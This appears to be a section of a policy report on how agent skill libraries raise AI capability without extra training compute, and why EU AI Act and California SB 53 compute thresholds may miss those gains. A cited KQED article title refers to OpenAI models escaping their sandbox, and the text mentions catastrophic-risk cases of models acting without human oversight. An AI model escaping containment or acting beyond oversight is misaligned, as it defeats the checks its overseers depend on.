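*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan et al., 2026) tests whether lessons from one task carry over to related ones. Its 180 tasks are divided into 30 families, each built around one procedure. An agent works through three tasks from a family and can update its skills after each. Its skill library is then frozen, and it attempts three harder tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, another offers a tempting shortcut that gives a wrong result, and the last requires several skills.

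Across ten models, average success on the harder tasks was 2.44 percentage points lower with fixed, human-edited skills than without skills, or about two tasks in 90. Two models improved, one stayed level and seven got worse. When the agents could update these skills after every practice task, average success was 0.78 points higher than without skills.

These results are not directly comparable with SkillsBench. Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in the starting skills, so that agents would have something to learn, and then tested the situations that the skills didn't cover. Their result applies to incomplete skills in unfamiliar conditions, which is a common situation outside benchmarks, but it doesn't show that well-matched skills are useless.

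Agents often did better with records of their earlier attempts than with skills distilled from those attempts. With the records, they completed 37.6% of the harder tasks on average, compared with 34.7% with no memory. Lei and colleagues conclude that models discard useful details when they summarise what they learned. Forcing the agents to save more scripts and reference files did not reliably solve this. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 37.8% to 40.0%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 35.6% to 27.8%.

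Skills refined for one kind of user can lower performance for another. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* describes PDF-handling skills that a system had refined on work from one professional role. The skills helped with more work for that role but lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points when agents used them for a different role.

### Skills made with one model and used by another

A developer can use a large model to work out a procedure and then give the resulting skill to a smaller model. This works in most experiments, though the benefit varies widely.

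*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test. Three models were used to build skills and five to apply them, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, web search, spreadsheets, long office documents and simulated household tasks. In 49 of the 56 cases where a model used another model's skills, it scored higher than it did without skills. On spreadsheets, for example, skills made with Qwen-3.6-27B raised the score of Qwen-3.5-9B, a model a third of its size, from 24.3% to 50.5%. Qwen-3.6-27B itself scored 40.8% without skills.

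Small models also produced skills that helped larger ones. Mathematics skills from Qwen-3.5-4B raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 33.0% to 67.5%. But Qwen's spreadsheet skills lowered Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. Those skills included workarounds for the small model's own weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line. Gemini could have written a complete script, but it followed the instructions and often ran out of steps before finishing. Of the seven cases in the experiment where skills lowered a score, five involved skills from the smallest model.

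The model using a skill also has to be able to follow it. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote skills for searching long documents that raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%, but the smaller model's own score fell slightly when it used them.

*SkillRevise* (2026) compares skills borrowed from another model with skills that each model had revised for itself. For 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved with its revised skills, the researchers gave those skills to four other models.

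| Model | Tasks solved without skills | With GPT-5.5's skills | With its own revised skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

All four models improved with the borrowed skills, but Opus gained about two thirds as much as it did with its own skills, and Kimi less than a fifth as much. The choice of tasks also favoured the borrowed skills, since all of those skills had already worked for GPT-5.5.

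Tan and colleagues chose harder cases, the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with the first drafts of its skills. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 9 of these tasks with their own first drafts. With the skills that GPT-5.5 had since revised, they solved 17 and 18, respectively, without doing any revision themselves. They solved more, 26 and 22, with skills they had revised themselves.

Other researchers report similar results with different models. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), skills exchanged between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash helped in 11 of 12 settings, by a modest 4.2 points on average. Moving skills between Claude Code and Codex helped in all 12. In *SkillCraft* (2026), four different models completed every task with skills written by Claude, though there were only eight. In *SkillAdam*, GPT-5.4-mini scored 81.3% as high as GPT-5.5 when both used the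 same skills. That figure compares total scores, so it includes tasks the smaller model could already do without the skills and overstates how much of the gain carried over.

Skills can also help with physical work. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) tested AI agents that controlled a real robot on six easy tasks, with five trials of each. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of the 30 trials (13.3%) on its own and 21 (70.0%) with skills made by GPT-6 Astra. In a simulator, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 12% to between 42% and 66%, depending on which of four models supplied the skills.

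Skills may improve performance most when they are based on attempts by several models. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, accuracy was 73.1% with skills based on attempts by a mixture of models, and 36.0% to 59.4% with skills based on one model's attempts. A public library that many people improve with different models could have the same advantage, although no experiment here has tested one.

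### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain measures the improvement from a skill by how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed the measure in 2023, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*.

Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with C operations, and suppose an improvement made after training lifts that score to P*. The next step is to find the larger amount of training compute, C′, at which a model without the improvement would also score P*:

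P(C′) = P*, and compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model's test score rises by 5 points each time its developer doubles the training compute. A skill that adds 15 points then has the same effect as three doublings, or 8 times the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 8. A skill that doesn't change the score has a gain of 1, and one that lowers the score has a gain below 1.

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to techniques such as better prompting, access to tools, and programs that guide a model through a task. Most techniques improved performance on a relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. These results were an early warning that training compute could understate what a finished system can do. The multipliers do not apply to today's skills, because the work predates the SKILL.md format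 by nearly two years and covers much weaker models.

Calculating new multipliers would not solve the problem, because the answer depends heavily on the task, as Tang and colleagues' results for two Qwen models show. The table estimates how much larger the 9-billion-parameter model would have to be to score as well without skills as it does with them, assuming that scores rise steadily each time a model's size triples. If developers train both sizes on the same number of tokens, compute increases by the same factor as size.

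| Benchmark | 9B model without skills | 27B model without skills | 9B model with its own skills | Equivalent increase in size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spreadsheets | 24.3% | 40.8% | 33.6% | 1.9 times |
| Office documents | 35.9% | 42.1% | 40.5% | 2.3 times |
| Household tasks | 34.7% | 52.8% | 63.4% | 5.7 times |
| Mathematics | 28.2% | 33.9% | 56.3% | about 220 times |
| Web search | 26.3% | 27.5% | 43.1% | about 5 million times |

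The last two figures are meaningless as estimates because the larger model barely outperforms the smaller one on those benchmarks. The calculation extends a nearly flat line until it reaches the score with skills. The larger model also belongs to a newer version of Qwen, so size isn't the only difference between them. Sometimes the calculation gives no estimate, as on SkillsBench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly lower without skills than the smaller V4 Flash. A line through those two scores slopes downwards, so no amount of extra compute along it would match the 17.2 points that Flash gained from skills.

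Even a sensible multiplier would apply only to the tasks that the skill covers, whereas extra training tends to improve a model across many subjects, including ones that nobody thought to test. The skill for hedge-fund filings added 68.5 points on its own task, but there is no reason to expect it to help an agent analyse proteins or schedule a factory. If it helped with nothing else, it would add only 0.8 points to the average across all 87 tasks. SkillsBench's 16.6-point gain required people to find suitable skills for every task. A better-trained model would improve on each task without that preparation.

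## What current laws count toward the threshold

Four details of the law determine whether a regulator has to examine an agent that has gained ability from skills: which computation counts as training, when the count stops, which companies have duties, and which later changes create new duties. The EU and California have specified much of this, but both finished their rules before the SKILL.md format appeared, and neither set of rules mentions skills.

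### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act's basic duties for the provider of a general-purpose model are to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The "provider" is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, regardless of where they are based or how much they earn. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language.

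Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

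The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition, having high-impact capabilities, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that figure, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue, with benchmark results or other evidence, that the model is not among the most advanced. Planned safeguards don't justify an exemption.

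A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could also have high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks for identifying such models. Until it does, a provider must notify the Commission under the guidelines only if its model passes the compute threshold or if it makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission just because its model does well on a benchmark by using skills.

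The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Which computation counts in the EU, and until when

The Act's main explanation of training compute is in recital 111, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret its articles. The total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

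The guidelines add a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private samples of text and trains on the best 10, it must count the work of generating all 100. It can leave out several other kinds of computation:

- safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model
- synthetic data that anyone can access
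- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one
- experiments that improve the model only through lessons learnt by humans.

It's unclear whether practice runs that produce a skill library count toward the threshold. They improve what an agent can do, so the general rule might include them. But all three examples in the recital lead to changes in the model's weights, and adding a skill doesn't change them. If an engineer reads the agent's attempts and writes the skill, the exemption for lessons written by humans probably applies. The guidelines don't list lessons that a model writes for itself.

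It is also unclear when the count ends. The recital mentions work "prior to deployment", but under the guidelines a model's lifecycle runs from the start of its large pre-training run through its release and use. Anything the provider develops from that run belongs to the same model. A provider below the threshold should keep tracking compute throughout the lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25 FLOP.

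These instructions are consistent if each new version counts as a new deployment, because fine-tuning after the first release then comes before the next one. But a skill added to a model already in use has no such release date. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### When another company modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model somebody else trained becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

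If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The rule is relative to the original compute because a larger model takes more compute to process the same amount of extra data. That makes sense for fine-tuning, but skills take so little compute that it is a poor indicator of the changes the rule is meant to detect.

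The definition of compute widens this gap. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. Practice runs and skill-writing update no parameters, so they don't count toward the one-third test, however many tokens they use. For a model with systemic risk, the broader definition applies, and it is again unclear whether skills count.

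A company that passes the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on all the duties for such models. The European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the threshold.

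The one-third rule may also let a model cross the systemic-risk threshold without triggering a notification. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the fine-tuning used only a sixth of the original compute, so the company normally wouldn't become a provider. The original provider didn't do the extra training, so it appears to have no duty to notify either.

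### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

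Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* gives the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute. The others cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its measured capabilities, its reach in the EU market and its number of users.

The criterion on capabilities, point (e), is the most relevant to skills. It covers how many tasks a model can do without additional training, how well it adapts to new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can access. Skills help an agent with new tasks without additional training, and many include scripts the agent can run. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents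 as preliminary.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of answers, addresses the software around a model more directly. It says that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding", where scaffolding means a harness and the methods built into it. The Commission therefore knew before the model rules took effect that a compute threshold could miss risks from deployed systems.

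Designation is still a limited response to skills because the Commission designates a model, and a skill may be in one company's system but not another's. Annex XIII also doesn't specify whether testers should measure the model with the provider's skills, with the best public ones or with none.

Whether both models are given skills could change the result, because the standard is equivalence with the most advanced models. On SkillsBench, for example, GLM 5.1 with skills beat GPT-5.5 only when GPT-5.5 had none. A regulator who gave skills only to GLM 5.1 would have a stronger case for designating it than one who gave skills to both.

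### What changed in the EU in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, and appears to have left the threshold rules unchanged. The rules for general-purpose models "continue to apply as planned", according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The euaiact.com guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes, none to Article 51 or Annex XIII.

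The amending law also keeps the definition of a general-purpose model. It rewords one of the Act's definitions, that of "safety component", and adds two that classify companies by size, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now has sole responsibility for certain AI systems built on those models, so it can investigate some of the products in which people use skills. This change doesn't add skills to the compute total or make a product's developer the provider of the underlying model.

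The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 prioritized a review of the threshold over work on systemic-risk criteria. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

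### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to integer arithmetic.

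The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) The law sets no date at which counting ends. Only the 10^26 figure determines whether a model is in the class. Unlike EU law, this law provides no power to designate models below the threshold.

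Whether a skill is a "material modification" is open to argument. SB 53 defines model weights separately but does not limit material modifications to changes in weights. It also defines an AI model broadly, as an engineered or machine-based "system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Under this wording, a developer that always supplies a model with a built-in skill library might be modifying the model.

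The stronger reading is that compute used to create skills doesn't count toward the threshold. The law lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change a model's weights, before a general phrase, and courts often read such a phrase as covering only similar things. The law also counts the computing power with which a foundation model "was trained", and an agent can use a skill without any training.

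Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained a frontier model or started training one. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that only adds skills to another company's model is neither, because it has done no training.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. The report includes details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce them. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

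A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law doesn't define the term, but a large developer's framework has to describe how the company decides when a modification is substantial. Adding a powerful skill library could count if the company's test is a rise in measured capability, but not if the test is further training.

Smaller frontier developers also have to report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework. They can decide what "substantially modified" means without first publishing a test.

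The definition of catastrophic risk is also unclear about added software. It excludes harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. A script in a skill is other software, so the exclusion might apply if the script could do the damage by itself. It would be much harder to argue that the model made no material contribution if it had to choose targets and correct errors.

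California's legislature accepted in SB 53's findings that the threshold might not be enough, because models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The California Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

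New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models that, like California's, focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as models trained on the outputs of such a model at a cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting its $500 million revenue test. The clause on training with another model's outputs shows that lawmakers had considered capability passing between models, but only through training.

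South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The act places its safety duties on AI systems and requires operators to manage risk throughout a system's lifecycle. The operator of a system above the threshold may therefore have to consider skills when it assesses risks. Adding skills to a smaller system would not bring it above the threshold.

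### The example model under EU and Californian law

Training the model from the earlier example took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and its agent then used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP on a billion tokens of practice. Whether the practice counts toward the threshold depends on what the developer does with the results.

| Use of the practice runs | EU total | Californian total |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the weights on the agent's attempts | Training counts, and so does generating the attempts if they stay private | Training counts; generating the attempts is unclear |
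| A model turns the attempts into skills | Unclear | Unclear, but probably doesn't count |
| An employee reads the attempts and writes skills | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Another company runs the practice and makes skills for its own product | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The unclear entries don't change where this model stands relative to the thresholds. If every operation counted, the EU total would rise from 9 × 10^24 to 9.0002 × 10^24 FLOP. Providers report totals to two significant figures, so they would report 9.0 × 10^24 either way. The model is at 9% of California's threshold.

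In the EU, the developer has the basic duties of a general-purpose model provider, since the model was trained with well over 10^23 FLOP. The developer has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. The developer may not have to mention the library in its technical documentation, because a skill may count as part of a product built on the model rather than part of the model itself.

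The Commission would have the strongest case for designation if the provider supplied the skill library alongside the model and tests showed performance close to that of the most advanced systems. The case would be weaker if users had installed the skills themselves, because the provider might not know which skills they used or what those skills did. Neither Annex XIII nor the guidelines explain how to treat capability that appears only in some users' systems.

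If another company builds the library, it does not become a provider under the one-third test, which requires more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP of parameter updates, because making skills involves none. If it fine-tuned the model instead, it could train on nearly 5 trillion tokens before reaching that figure. A company that could not find out or estimate the original compute would have a replacement limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it would reach after fine-tuning on about 56 billion tokens.

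The company may still have duties for its own product. The AI Act regulates some AI systems according to the risks of their intended use, so an agent that screens job applicants can be high-risk with or without skills. These rules don't give the company the duties that come with a systemic-risk model.

California's SB 53 places no duties on the developer for this model, even if the skill library raises the agent's performance above that of a frontier model. The law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold, but doesn't require it.

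California's rules are unclear only for a much larger model. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and then adds the same skill library to its service. The model already counts as a frontier model, so the compute total no longer matters. The company must publish a new transparency report only if adding the library creates a "substantially modified version" under the company's own test.

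## Which skill gains a compute threshold misses

Making a skill takes so little computation that it almost never pushes a model over a compute threshold. Whether the law covers the added capability therefore depends on the base model's training compute and on who adds the skill. A developer can build skills into its product before release, and another company or a user can add them afterwards.

### Four cases

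| Base model | Its developer adds the skill before release | Someone else adds the skill after release |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | The duties apply, and the developer can test the model with the skill | The duties apply, but the assessment describes the model without the skill |
| Below the threshold | The duties never start, although the developer knows about the skill | The duties never start, and perhaps nobody has tested the combination |

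Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, writes a skill library for it and releases the two together. The model is above both the European and Californian thresholds, so the developer has to assess its risks, and the skills are already available for that assessment. The assessment misses the capability they add only if the developer tests the model without them. That could happen, because neither set of rules requires developers to load skills for a test.

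An assessment that was accurate on the day of release can become wrong when someone other than the developer adds the skill later. In SkillsBench, for example, no agent could analyse hedge funds' filings without a skill. A developer that tested its model on this task before anyone had written the skill would have concluded that the model couldn't do it. The developer already has the duty in this case, but its assessment is out of date. The same is true if the developer adds the skill itself after release, though it then at least knows about the change.

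Later checks may also miss these gains. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires monitoring after release, which could detect a popular public skill but probably not one that a company keeps to itself. California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but thousands of new skills can appear in a single day.

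If the base model is below the threshold, the duties for the most capable models do not apply, even if the developer supplies the skills and has measured how much they add. GLM 5.1 would probably be an example in the EU if Zhipu AI sold it with the SkillsBench skills. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, but California has no such power.

Regulators are least likely to hear about a capability gain when a company other than the developer adds a skill to a model below the threshold. The developer had no duty to look for catastrophic risks before release, and adding the skill doesn't make the other company a provider.

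The same model can fall in different rows of the table depending on the jurisdiction. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. If a customer adds a powerful skill to it, its European assessment becomes outdated, and it has no Californian assessment because none was required.

### Gains from outside the base model

Skills are one example of progress that comes from outside the base model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Position* that "model-level governance" becomes less effective as more progress comes this way. They use the term for measures based on what a model can do, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, protecting its weights and training it to refuse harmful requests. Developers take most of these measures before release, so they need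 to know in advance what people will be able to do with the model.

Goemans and colleagues call improvements that don't come from a better base model "non-model gains" and divide them into inference, systems and asset gains.

Inference gain is the improvement that comes from letting a model use more computation on a task. A method for combining a model's own attempts made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

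Systems gain comes from tools, instructions and software around the model. Skills fall into this category, although Goemans and colleagues don't discuss them by name. Their main example is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software. Other groups have since built similar systems, some with few resources. Most products built on a model add less than this, and standard tools no longer change a model's risks much. But once people know how to build an unusually capable system, the method can spread freely, whereas a company can keep a model's weights secret. Skills can spread especially easily because the method is already written down in files that anyone can copy.

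Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's expertise in nuclear physics. Its size is hard to estimate because few people have access to both the asset and the model. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

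A single skill can produce all of these gains. It might tell the agent to write 100 solutions and compare them, supply a script for the comparison, and include a company's confidential test data. A developer could reproduce the first two parts in its own tests but would need the company's data to reproduce the third.

### How far the base model limits the gain

Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any addition can do. Big Sleep and many other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. If weak models gain little from additions, supervising the strongest base models would cover most of the danger.

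The researchers reply that additions let more people do harm, even if the most capable systems always use frontier models. Better tools and methods improve what cheaper, more widely available models can do, so more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even though the highest level hasn't changed. The researchers therefore want to keep existing model-level governance measures and add to them.

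The skill experiments support parts of both arguments. The weakest model in SkillsBench gained the least, so a model evidently needs some ability before a skill can help it much. But GLM 5.1 gained the most despite starting well behind GPT-5.5, so a model can be some way behind the frontier and still gain a lot.

Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to matter less as base models improve, because a better model needs less help. Complex systems with many steps and tools could gain more, because a better model makes fewer mistakes along the way. If they are right, an assessment of a frontier model could understate its later capability by more with each generation.

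### Better algorithms have a separate effect

Besides skills, better algorithms can keep a capable model below a threshold, because they get more capability out of each operation during training. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and he credited better algorithms.

Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report when releasing it. The statement about "most" models could exclude the largest Claude models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's best model was below the threshold.

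A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. One estimate cited earlier is that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. President Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, 38 months before McCandlish's statement. At that pace, the improvement since then is

2^(38/9) ≈ 19

A developer in December 2026 could therefore use about 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model as good as one that took 10^26 in 2023. The threshold hasn't changed, but a model trained with enough compute to reach it is now much more capable. The true rate could be higher or lower than the estimate, and it differs between tasks.

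Better algorithms and skills both weaken the link between training compute and capability, but they call for different remedies. An algorithm used in training changes the weights, so testers can measure its effect by testing the base model alone. Lowering the threshold would bring more of these models under supervision, and testers would then see what they can do. A skill's effect appears only when testers use the skill. For skills, a lower threshold would only require more base models to be assessed, and those assessments could still leave the skills out.

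### Compute as a first filter

A threshold can be useful even if it measures capability badly, as the research group Epoch AI argued in a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind. Compute still has the practical advantages that first attracted lawmakers, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest training runs. Regulators can therefore use compute to choose which models to examine, then examine those models to find out what each can do.

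Medical screening uses age in a similar way. A clinic that invites everyone over 50 for a test isn't diagnosing them all with the disease.

California's law favours rules with these practical advantages. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists these recommendations as due every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how complicated it is to decide, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three criteria, while capability with skills does badly because nobody can know before training which skills other people will write.

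A compute threshold also lets regulators concentrate on fewer models, since thorough checks take too much time and expertise to do for every one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future laws, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and government bodies check what they disclose. But for a model below the threshold, the law requires no transparency report or risk assessment that could reveal that the filter was wrong to exclude it.

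Mistakes in the two directions have different costs. If the filter selects a harmless model, its developer pays for unnecessary tests. If it passes over a dangerous model, no required test follows. Skills make the costlier mistake more likely, because a model can become dangerous after the filter has passed over it. For a particular dangerous task, the filter is safe if

b + g < d

for every model below the threshold. Here b is the base model's score on the task, g is the most that skills and other additions could add to that score, and d is the score at which regulators would consider the system dangerous.

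If g is small, a regulator can almost ignore it and set the threshold by looking at base models, but it was large on the hedge-fund task. It also varies by model and task, so no single amount of compute can guarantee safety on every task. A regulator who keeps the filter needs to set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for additions, and testers need to include those additions when they examine the models the filter selects.

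California Governor Gavin Newsom also questioned the use of size alone when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in 2024. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", according to the veto message quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In a report after the veto, experts recommended considering "evaluations of risk" and a model's "downstream footprint" as well as its size, according to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

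SB 53 nevertheless uses only compute to decide which models it covers. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, legislators addressed opposition to the bill by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. The audits would have mattered for the first-filter argument because they would have provided an outside check on the models that the threshold selects.

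### Counting more kinds of compute

One proposed fix is to count compute that current totals leave out. Epoch AI points out that pre-training was 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers have since put much more compute into later stages and supporting work.

These stages can add more capability per operation than pre-training. OpenAI's o1 is probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which Epoch AI thinks used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer on each question. The threshold counts operations in reasoning training and pre-training equally, although the same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have improved the score.

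Other computation can be missing from the total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the model's pre-training budget. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but Biden's order didn't.

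Counting the teacher's training compute would put some student models above the EU's threshold. Suppose a developer trains a student with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its teacher took 2 × 10^25. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training, so the student is well below the threshold. If it did, the total would be 2.3 × 10^25, and the student would be above. But the same rule would cover every student of that teacher, including one small enough to run on a phone, so regulators would need another way to exempt the students that had learned little.

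Even a complete count of the operations spent on skills would achieve almost nothing. A regulator could give extra weight to operations that improve capability more, but in the worked example each operation spent on the library would have to count 5,000 times to bring the model up to the European threshold. That weight would be far too high for a library that barely helped. Weighting would also have no effect on a skill written by a person, because its operation count is zero.

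Epoch AI doesn't present better counting as a complete solution. It notes that if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, regulators could update the threshold periodically. It considers the number of other methods a harder problem, because researchers don't know how much each adds or how they interact.

### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for US legislation, a tenth of California's figure and the same as the EU's. At the pace of algorithmic progress assumed above, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 30 months of improvement. By the same assumption, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold, so the proposal would still be more lenient than his threshold was then.

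David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller companies (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He said leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold 100 times lower could apply rules meant for advanced systems to less capable ones. Large companies could more easily afford to comply, which would give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

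McCandlish's statement weakens this argument's claim about capability. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of the compute that Sacks attributes to leading models, so a model that used far less than 10^27 FLOP is not necessarily a minor one.

The concern about cost is harder to dismiss. If a chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Staff and failed experiments would add to that. Few independent developers could afford it, but a well-funded start-up could, and it might have little revenue when the duties began.

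Legislators could reduce the burden by combining a lower compute threshold with a revenue test like the one SB 53 already uses for its most demanding duties. But revenue is a poor indicator of what a model can do, so a small company's model would escape the full assessment even if it became dangerous once someone added skills.

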